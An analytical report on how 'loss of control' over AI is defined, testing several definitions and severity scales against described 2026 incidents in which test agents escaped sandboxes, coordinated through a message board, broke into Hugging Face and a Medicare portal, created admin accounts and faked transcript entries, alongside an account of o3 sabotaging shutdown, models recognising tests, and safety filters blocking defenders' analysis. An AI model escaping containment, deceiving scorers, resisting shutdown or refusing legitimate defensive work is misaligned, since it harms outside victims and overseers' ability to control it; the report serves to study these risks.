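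Some cases of loss of control are neither active nor passive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous agent, and that some existing agents have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. An agent released deliberately doesn't need to defeat any oversight, and no one has become careless about watching it, because whoever released it never intended to watch it.

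Passive loss of control can make active loss easier. For example, doctors who approve an AI system's recommendations in seconds are unlikely to notice if it starts to conceal something from them.

### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control, whereas the definitions so far give a yes-or-no answer. To derive these degrees, they reviewed 130 research works and kept the scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, including the very broad Hawley-Blumenthal one. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a major war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

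They wanted to place each scenario on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun, which involves both keeping the system from doing anything more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. For example, unplugging a system that has helped release a virus doesn't stop the epidemic.

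Persistence is different from irreversibility, because harm can be interrupted without being undone. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. In the earlier example of the hospital that loses its records and backups, persistence is low because staff cut the program off within an hour, even though the records are gone forever.

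The graph led to three categories. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Examples include the incident with the furniture shop's chatbot and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, after a user had told it only to find the cheapest option.

Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can eventually manage it. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline while the AI resists, and recovery is slow. The other four scenarios are Strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, and all four end in extinction.

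Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the Bounded and Strict categories. A Deviation doesn't qualify, however clearly the system disobeyed.

### What the dollar figures do

Few scenarios include exact figures for how many people suffer or for how long, so Stix and colleagues used economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. They argue that events which hurt more people, or take longer to stop, usually cost more. Longer blackouts, for example, tend to do more economic damage.

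They put the costs on a logarithmic scale on which $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion and scores about 71.

The boundary between a Deviation and a loss of control is $1.4 billion in losses, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 exercise in which the American government listed events that could threaten national security at home. The list included cyberattacks on data that caused losses of at least $1 billion, a figure Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. Officials already know this threshold, but it is the highest of the exercise's economic thresholds, and the one for floods and earthquakes was $100 million. All 12 scenarios are far above both, but the choice of threshold would determine whether a real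 incident that cost half a billion dollars counted as a Deviation or a loss of control.

A purely economic threshold can also give strange results. If an AI system caused a hospital to give a dozen patients a fatal dose, the economic loss would probably be well below $1.4 billion. The event would count as a Deviation if staff stopped the system quickly, though few people would describe a dozen deaths as "some harm or inconvenience". Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be the best measure, and suggest that later researchers could measure effects on health or wellbeing instead.

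A more serious weakness is that they used the same cost estimate for both axes, because the scenarios contain so little information about persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph effectively has only one dimension. It cannot show the cases in which severity and persistence differ most, which are enormous harms that people stop at once and small harms that they can never stop.

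Stix and colleagues also infer too much from the absence of low-cost scenarios when they conclude that the term doesn't cover events below the line. Researchers tend to write about dramatic events, and the requirement that a scenario have a calculable cost favours extinction, which Stix and colleagues admit is unusually easy to price. Less costly events could therefore be missing from the scenarios and still count as loss of control.

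Finally, the method leaves out human disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain to estimate in dollars. Suppose AI systems come to run a country's courts and ministries, and its citizens never regain any say, though they stay healthy and the economy grows. Measured in dollars, this might even look like a gain. It is neither Bounded, because people can't undo it, nor Strict, because it isn't worldwide or maximally severe. The three degrees therefore don't cover lasting harm short of extinction, which a society might reasonably fear almost as much as extinction itself.

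### A scale for warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that the operator "is no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". Their scale measures how strong the evidence is that such a state is approaching. They took the approach from intelligence agencies, which watched for troop deployments and equipment build-ups during the Cold War to give early warning of an attack.

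They list seven behaviours to watch for:

- scheming
- deception
- manipulation
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- competently pursuing the wrong goal
- gradually drifting away from aligned behaviour

Level 0 is normal operation, with none of these behaviours. At Level 1, they appear only in research. In a Palisade Research experiment, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials so it could continue its task. Because this happened in a controlled experiment, it justifies no more than Level 1 by itself.

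Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and large-scale harm is occurring.

This scale can rank events in the opposite order from Stix and colleagues' three degrees. Suppose a single AI agent destroys a stock exchange's records, at a cost of $5 billion, and nothing similar happens elsewhere. The cost makes this a Bounded loss of control, but it fits Level 2 because it is an isolated incident. Now suppose thousands of AI shopping assistants tell customers small lies to close sales. If the total cost is low, this is only a Deviation, but the incidents are widespread enough for Level 4.

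An incident can fit more than one level. The stock exchange incident also meets a criterion for Level 4 because it caused measurable harm, and the chatbot's discount would too if the price of a sofa counted as harm. A government that used the scale would need to specify how much harm qualifies an incident for Level 4.

The scale doesn't separate recoverable from unrecoverable failures very well. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set a threshold above which systems "cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures". But a company could cross that threshold and still recover by scrapping its servers and buying new ones, though this would be expensive. Stix and colleagues would classify such a case as Bounded loss of control.

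### Whether the term needs a sharp boundary

Both scales have arbitrary boundaries. An event that costs $1.3 billion isn't different in kind from one that costs $1.5 billion. Control is also lost by degrees, so any line between having it and losing it is arbitrary, but that doesn't necessarily make loss of control impossible to define.

People can agree on a legal boundary without believing that it marks a natural division. Many countries, for example, set adulthood at 18 because the law needs a line somewhere, although nobody matures overnight. Stix and colleagues likewise say that their boundaries for loss of control aren't exact.

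The term "loss of control" is no more precise in aviation, where it can mean an aircraft's deviation from its intended flightpath. Every flight deviates a little because the air moves, and the definition sets no threshold in metres or degrees. The term is still useful because a spin is easy to tell from rough air, and investigators can disagree about the cases in between without abandoning the category.

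The AI definitions, by contrast, disagree about clear cases. The shop's chatbot clearly meets the Hawley-Blumenthal definition but clearly not Bengio and colleagues'. More precise boundaries would not resolve the disagreement, because the two texts describe different events.

Aviation has a similar split. Loss of control can mean that an aircraft has left its intended path or, for unmanned aircraft, as Stix and colleagues note, that the remote pilot cannot command it. A drone that loses its radio link and flies home along its programmed route meets only the second definition, while a plane that a gust blows off course with all its controls working meets only the first. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is mostly about leaving the path, and the European code is about losing command. People who use the term in different senses can agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether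 it was a loss of control.

Stix and colleagues conclude that other industries are of limited help in defining loss of control, since the term's meaning varies so much even within a single industry. In the nuclear industry, it can refer to a runaway chain reaction or to a missing radioactive source. The AI field therefore can't simply borrow a definition, but it could still have its own, just as engineers who look for missing sources can use a different definition from those who design reactors.

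The comparison with aircraft has two limits. A pilot knows the intended route before take-off, but people rarely write down everything they want from an AI agent, so there is often no agreed path from which to measure a deviation. Stix and colleagues also point out that other industries haven't had to account for a system that might itself cause the loss of control. An AI system might, for example, hide a problem from the people monitoring it.

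### Defining the event and detecting it

A good definition of loss of control doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice when it happens. Doctors know what a heart attack is, but they can miss one in a patient who feels no pain.

Some definitions are much easier to check than others. An engineer can test part of the European definition by ordering a model to shut down and seeing whether it does, although a model that obeys in a drill might not obey when it matters. Bengio and colleagues' definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, which people can only predict or learn through repeated failed attempts. That makes the definition useful for deciding which disasters to prepare for, but of little use for detecting a loss of control as it happens.

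Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which warning signs of loss of control are best, and no clear thresholds in companies' safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with limited checking by independent evaluators.

Those tests are also becoming less reliable, because models can sometimes recognise them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an evaluation by Apollo Research in which Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often said that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that the results weren't reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

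Investigators may also struggle to reconstruct an incident afterwards. The European Commission gives this as one reason for companies to keep records before anything goes wrong. By the time they become aware of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost. There may also be no single moment when control is lost. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which a society is already heading for a disaster before any damage appears.

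Lawmakers could avoid some of these difficulties by separating the definition of loss of control from the trigger for reporting it. A law might define loss of control by what people can no longer do, but require a report whenever a system is still running ten minutes after an authorised person has ordered it to stop. Many of the reports would be about ordinary software faults. The trigger would also miss a passive loss of control, because nobody would have ordered the system to stop.

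## The AI incidents of 2026 tested against the definitions

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 would not have triggered a duty to report any system that keeps running after an order to stop. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. For eight days, nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in, so nobody ordered the agents to stop.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

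OpenAI had set the agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent receives a piece of software with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI explains that it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents could install software packages from a shared internal server.

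Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Less of it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that group. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but agents that were stuck found they could leave messages for others on the package server and use it to reach the internet.

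METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent coordinated the others, sending them hundreds of assignments.

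The agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, after finding login credentials on the public internet and several previously unknown flaws. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents did this. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the attack did nothing for the agents' scores.

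There is little sign that the agents were trying to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because the target was outside its task, but carried on after one of the others posted "GO" on the message board.

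Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced stolen credentials, and the agents lost access on 13 July. Many of their runs had ended the day before, for reasons METR couldn't establish.

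When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines. Open-weight models are harder to recall if something goes wrong, but in this case that also meant nobody could cut off the company's access during the cleanup.

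Meanwhile, on 19 July, the agents gained administrator access to a group of servers on OpenAI's own research network, and the unusual activity set off an alert. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. By the early hours of 20 July, its staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI stopped all use of the main research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed.

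### The delays

OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because it reviewed old training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. An agent running an unreleased model had accessed non-public statistics through a web portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and reports OpenAI's statement that the agent saw no personal health records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents, adds that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August and that Australian officials saw OpenAI's email a day after it arrived.

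| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 18 June |
| The victim notices | By 13 July (2 days) | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI notices its agents' behaviour | 19 July (8 days) | By 12 August (up to 55 days) |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the victim | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (up to 55 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (84 days) |
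| The public learns that OpenAI's agents did it | 21 July (10 days) | Late September (about 14 weeks) |

OpenAI was slower in July than the table suggests. In late May, 46 days before the agents ran anything on Hugging Face's servers, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents communicating through the package server. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI's repair also happened to wipe the message board, and the company restarted the tests on 7 July. The people leading the repair didn't realise how significant the message board was.

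Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. In terms of the control loop, OpenAI had sensed the problem and was able to intervene, but its staff decided wrongly or never got the information. OpenAI says a monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. The company reached this conclusion after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

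The Medicare delay included up to 55 days when nobody had noticed the breach and at least another 29 after OpenAI knew about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and apologised. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

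Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three models were involved, that the tests were misconfigured and that they dated back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. If the earliest breach took place in April, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later.

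### Two trading failures

Far simpler software has caused bigger losses in much less time. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report, American market regulators traced the fall largely to a program that an investment fund started at 2:32 pm to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. When high-speed traders began rapidly passing the contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price stopped falling. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a cent.

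On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital switched on new trading software, but a technician had forgotten to copy it to one of eight servers. A disused program on that server started sending orders without keeping count of what it had already bought and sold. Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that nobody had acted on 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error before the market opened. Staff initially made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Knight lost more than $460 million and merged with a rival within a year.

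Neither program hid anything or tried another route when blocked. Both failures were also immediately obvious from prices and account balances. An agent that reads some non-public health statistics does far less financial damage, but gives nobody a reason to look. None of the definitions of loss of control accounts for how noticeable a failure is. Stix and colleagues use "persistence" to refer to how hard the harm is to interrupt, and anyone who knew about the Medicare agent could have interrupted it easily.

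### Which definitions the incidents meet

| Definition or scale | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches | Trading failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if trading software counts as AI |
| European Commission | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally | No |
| Somani and colleagues | Arguable | No | Arguable | No |
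| Shanghai statement, both Singapore Consensus texts, Bengio and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Probably a Deviation | Deviation | Probably a Deviation | Outside its scope, though Knight's loss is below the line |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 2 or higher | Level 2 or higher | Outside its scope |

All three AI cases easily meet the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, because the systems went beyond their intended scope. They also meet the European wording if losing any one of the abilities to "direct, modify, or shut down" a system is enough. OpenAI could shut its agents down as soon as it tried, but it clearly hadn't been able to direct them reliably. The European code also requires a significant effect on the EU market. The break-in at a platform that developers across Europe use comes closer to meeting that requirement than the discount on a sofa.

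The Hugging Face incident arguably meets one of the two parts of Bengio and colleagues' definition, because from 11 to 19 July the agents did things that nobody had directed and that nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop. It does not meet the other part, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, because OpenAI stopped most of the activity within about a day of the alert. The Singapore wordings exclude the incident for much the same reason. This result does not depend on how the agents behaved, and the incident might have qualified if the same agents had been somewhere OpenAI couldn't reach.

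RAND's definition, in Somani and colleagues' report, requires the consequences to be "potentially catastrophic". Oversight plainly failed to constrain the agents, but whether the consequences meet that test depends on whether we count only what happened or also what could have happened. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets that other companies download from it, so the actual consequences were limited. But an agent with administrator access might have been able to tamper with some of them. The same question applies, on a smaller scale, to the malicious package in Anthropic's incident. It is hard to see how reading Medicare statistics could have led to a catastrophe.

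On Stix and colleagues' scale, whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on its cost. Information Age reports that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents. At $500,000 a day, it would take 2,800 days, or more than seven and a half years, to reach the $1.4 billion at which a Deviation becomes a loss of control. This leaves out Hugging Face's spending and OpenAI's losses from delaying its own training runs, which could be much larger. Knight's $460 million loss scores about 59 by the same formula, just below the boundary of 62. A loss that nearly destroyed a company would therefore count as minor, which is another reason to doubt a purely economic boundary.

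A small episode on 19 July suggests that the harm also lasted a little longer than the quick shutdown implies. Agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Preventing this would have required finding and removing those keys and code, as well as stopping the earlier agents.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rate a case Level 4 if it involves three or more of their warning behaviours. The agents at Hugging Face acquired resources without authorisation and competently pursued the wrong goal. Some also practised deception. METR found fake entries, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The Medicare breach is only Level 2 on its own. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did something unintended, so the breach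 could be part of a Level 3 or Level 4 pattern. The scale doesn't specify whether to rate the incident or the pattern.

Whether the loss of control at Hugging Face was active or passive is also debatable. The agents got around the barriers meant to keep them offline and tried to falsify the record of what they had done, which is active even if the aim was only to fool a scorer. But the loss also looks passive, because the staff who let the run continue on 27 June could have stopped it.

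Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers for about two days, but it had never been able to direct or stop OpenAI's agents. A definition based only on whether the developer can shut down its model excludes this loss.

### What officials and critics have called them

As late as 23 June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, said that nobody had confirmed a real-world incident. The Medicare breach had happened five days earlier. OpenAI's agents had been using message boards since May, and some OpenAI staff knew it. The paper's statement was accurate at the time, but it depended on what companies had noticed and chosen to publish.

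OpenAI's vocabulary changed over the summer. OpenAI (2026) called the attack a "security incident during model evaluation" when it announced its involvement on 21 July. By 26 August it was calling the attack a "warning shot" which showed that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", but it stopped just short of saying that the attack was one. At the Australian inquiry the company preferred "misalignment", which describes what the agents were trying to do and leaves open whether anyone could have stopped them.

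Most officials have avoided the term too. Jo Briskey, who chairs the Australian inquiry, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Senator Hawley told OpenAI in a letter that it had been "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour. The incident clearly counts as a loss of control under his own bill, but recklessness is a charge against people, and it fits the decision of 27 June well.

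The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, quotes the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to these cases, so an incident that meets the Commission's description of loss of control may fall outside its rules.

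Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called the attack a "foreseeable governance failure", pointing out that OpenAI had chosen to build the system, set the test's goals and leave safeguards off. He is right that the company is responsible, but it can be responsible and still have lost control, just as someone who starts a fire can be to blame for it and be unable to direct where it spreads. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence by one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Gardels treats it as the moment when a theoretical worry became real. Both claims are mainly about what will come next, so the facts of July can't settle them.

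### What the incidents add to the experiments

Before these incidents, most of the evidence about loss of control came from experiments. Uuk and colleagues, whose review appeared in October 2026, assessed the quality of 19 such studies. They looked for eight properties that could help a system escape control:

- agency, or the ability to pursue complex goals independently
- autonomous replication
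- goal misgeneralisation, as in the agent that ran to the coin's old location
- persuasion
- reward hacking, which means earning a high score in an unintended way
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, including a model's knowledge of what it is
- strategic deception

The reviewers judged each study by three kinds of validity. If researchers report that a model lied to its supervisor in a simulated office, construct validity is whether the test measured deception, since the model might have been repeating a story from its training data. Content validity is whether the test covered enough kinds of deception, and external validity is whether the model would do the same in a real office. Three of the reviewers separately rated each study as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. One "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence speculative. If the ratings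 were mostly "caution", the reviewers judged the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what the study had found. If they were mostly "reasonable", the reviewers judged it highly plausible or highly implausible.

The reviewers' overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is small. Six of the eight properties got the same verdict. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The reviewers rated situational awareness weakly implausible and replication speculative, since the only two studies of replication had conflicting results. No study had high external validity. The reviewers suspect that the sample favours striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

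The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it has no direct evidence about the models that attacked Hugging Face. The incidents help most by supplying the realism that experiments lack. Uuk and colleagues suggest that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because a responsible researcher can't let an AI system attack a real company. OpenAI did this by accident, and its agents faced real security and a real victim, with no researcher's script to tempt them into attacking. The incidents therefore support the case for reward hacking considerably more strongly than the two studies in the review do.

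The evidence for other properties is more mixed. The agents' fake transcript entries are evidence of deception, but they were aimed at a scorer, and METR found no case of agents using them to achieve a larger goal. The agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI was testing them, which suggests situational awareness, but they were wrong about the point they focused on most. The incident provides little evidence of replication. The agents put their own scripts on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that the models themselves ran outside machines OpenAI had chosen.

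The 700 attackers are closer to one observation of a group than to 700 separate pieces of evidence, because they read the same message board, took instructions from one another and mostly ran the same model. They also do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about companies' internal tests, where outsiders see very little.

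Much of the record also comes from the companies. METR's investigators couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators had so much text that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and they took some time to notice the errors these agents made. METR didn't study whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances.

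The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about whether the agents would have resisted a determined attempt to stop them. OpenAI made no such attempt during the attack, and when it finally acted, the shutdown worked. Uuk and colleagues review only active loss of control, in which a system resists. They leave out the passive kind, although people had their clearest chance to prevent the attack two weeks beforehand, when they decided to let the test continue.

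## Losing control gradually, without any system breaking its limits

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke through barriers that OpenAI had put up. People could also lose control without any such breach, by handing one task after another to AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation.

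The argument has five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law.
2. AI can replace people in most of these roles.
3. Competition rewards replacement, because a company or country that keeps people where AI is cheaper or better falls behind.
4. As institutions need people less, the pressure on them to serve people weakens.
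5. The economy, the state and culture influence one another, so when people lose influence over one, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others.

If all five hold, people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone, so making every system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

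Much of the argument depends on the first premise. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also influence institutions because institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may matter more, though people rarely notice it because they have never lived without it. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell what people want because people have money to spend, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work.

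### A state that no longer lives off wages

Imagine a country whose government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers spend. If emigration or strikes cut that $80 billion by a tenth, the government would lose $8 billion, or 8% of its revenue. It therefore has a strong reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content.

Over the next 20 years, companies replace most of their staff with AI. Parliament considers a law to slow this down, but drops it when the companies threaten to move to a neighbouring country that has no such law. The economy grows, and the government now raises $200 billion, with $190 billion from taxes on company profits and only $10 billion from taxes on workers. Losing a tenth of the taxes from workers would now cost it $1 billion, or 0.5% of its revenue. Spending on schools now brings the government little financial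 return, because almost all its revenue depends on data centres.

The government gives the unemployed an allowance, which keeps them out of poverty. But they no longer have work or taxes to withhold from the government, and it can withhold the allowance from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people who have lost their economic power must rely entirely on the government to treat them well. The government also automates much of its police and army, so it no longer has to worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

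In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well but have little say. Elections continue, and most people may be richer than before. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment would require considerably more to go wrong, since a government in such a rich economy could cheaply feed its citizens if it still wanted to.

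Rentier states, which live mainly off oil or similar income, provide some evidence for the fourth premise. Kulveit and colleagues cite 1980s research on how such governments become more independent of their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a healthy democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes wages, so we can't infer from it what happens to a democracy in which most wages disappear.

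*Position* (2026) draws on the example of rentier states to argue that governments should introduce a token tax, a tax on AI, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, but a government that relies on the tax for its income also depends on AI, and that dependence is the problem the tax is supposed to solve.

### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can try a thousand messages and see which ones win votes, but it can't quickly test whether its candidate would help create the society those voters want. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure and how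 well they can pursue goals they can't.

When people can't measure a goal, they usually choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime. At first the system suggests better patrols, and both reported and actual crime fall. Once the easy improvements run out, it suggests a longer complaint form, which reduces reports but not actual crime. Judged by the proxy, the form works as well as a patrol and costs much less. The same problem appeared on a small scale in the experiment where AI systems became more convincing to evaluators without becoming more accurate.

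The police could add a survey of victims, and Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as the arrangement becomes more complex, people will need AI to design the repairs too, and that AI will also be pursuing something measurable. He doubts there will be a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because many people really will be getting richer.

Christiano described what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume this failure. In their account, a company's AI can faithfully do what the company wants, and the problem is what companies have reason to want once they no longer need people.

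### When one malfunction would be enough

Gradually handing over tasks to AI also increases the damage a sudden failure can do. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough resources, access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People can create this state by giving systems more and more access, or a capable system can acquire access itself.

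The trigger is a malfunction, which can be misalignment or an ordinary fault. Some older GPT models, for example, explained the word "distribute" when asked about one rare string of characters. Such an error is harmless in a chat window, but an equally strange response from a system that balances a national power grid might not be.

Stix and colleagues advise companies to give a system only the permissions its task requires. But they expect companies to become less strict about this because broader access is so useful. They argue that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, and they compare every deployment to a roll of the dice.

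But the chance of an eventual disaster depends on whether the yearly risk falls. If the risk were 1% every year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If people learned enough to halve the risk each year, the total chance would stay below 2% however many years passed. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and they accept that strong safeguards could in theory prevent a disaster indefinitely. They make a good case that nobody can rule out malfunctions, but most malfunctions are trivial, and it is much harder to say how likely a disastrous one is.

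In his post, Christiano similarly imagines a society that depends so heavily on automated systems that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Gradual disempowerment could therefore end suddenly, although Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require it to.

### How well the premises hold up

Retired people are evidence against the first premise. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. This suggests that votes can protect people whose work the economy doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in a state that still depends on millions of other people, including the officials who count the votes and the police who enforce the result. Every democracy so far has depended on people in this way, so nobody knows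 whether votes would be enough without that dependence.

The second premise is a forecast, and early evidence about it may be misleading. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. Rising wages would therefore fit both their forecast and the more optimistic view that AI makes workers more productive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in the winning teams mostly defer to the AI, employment figures could look good while the work reflects human values less and less.

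Even if AI is better than people at most work, it may not take power from them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a wiki entry on a related argument about existential risk ("x-risk"), notes that owning far superior software doesn't generally seem to disempower people. A driver's satnav is better than she is at finding a route, but she still decides where to go.

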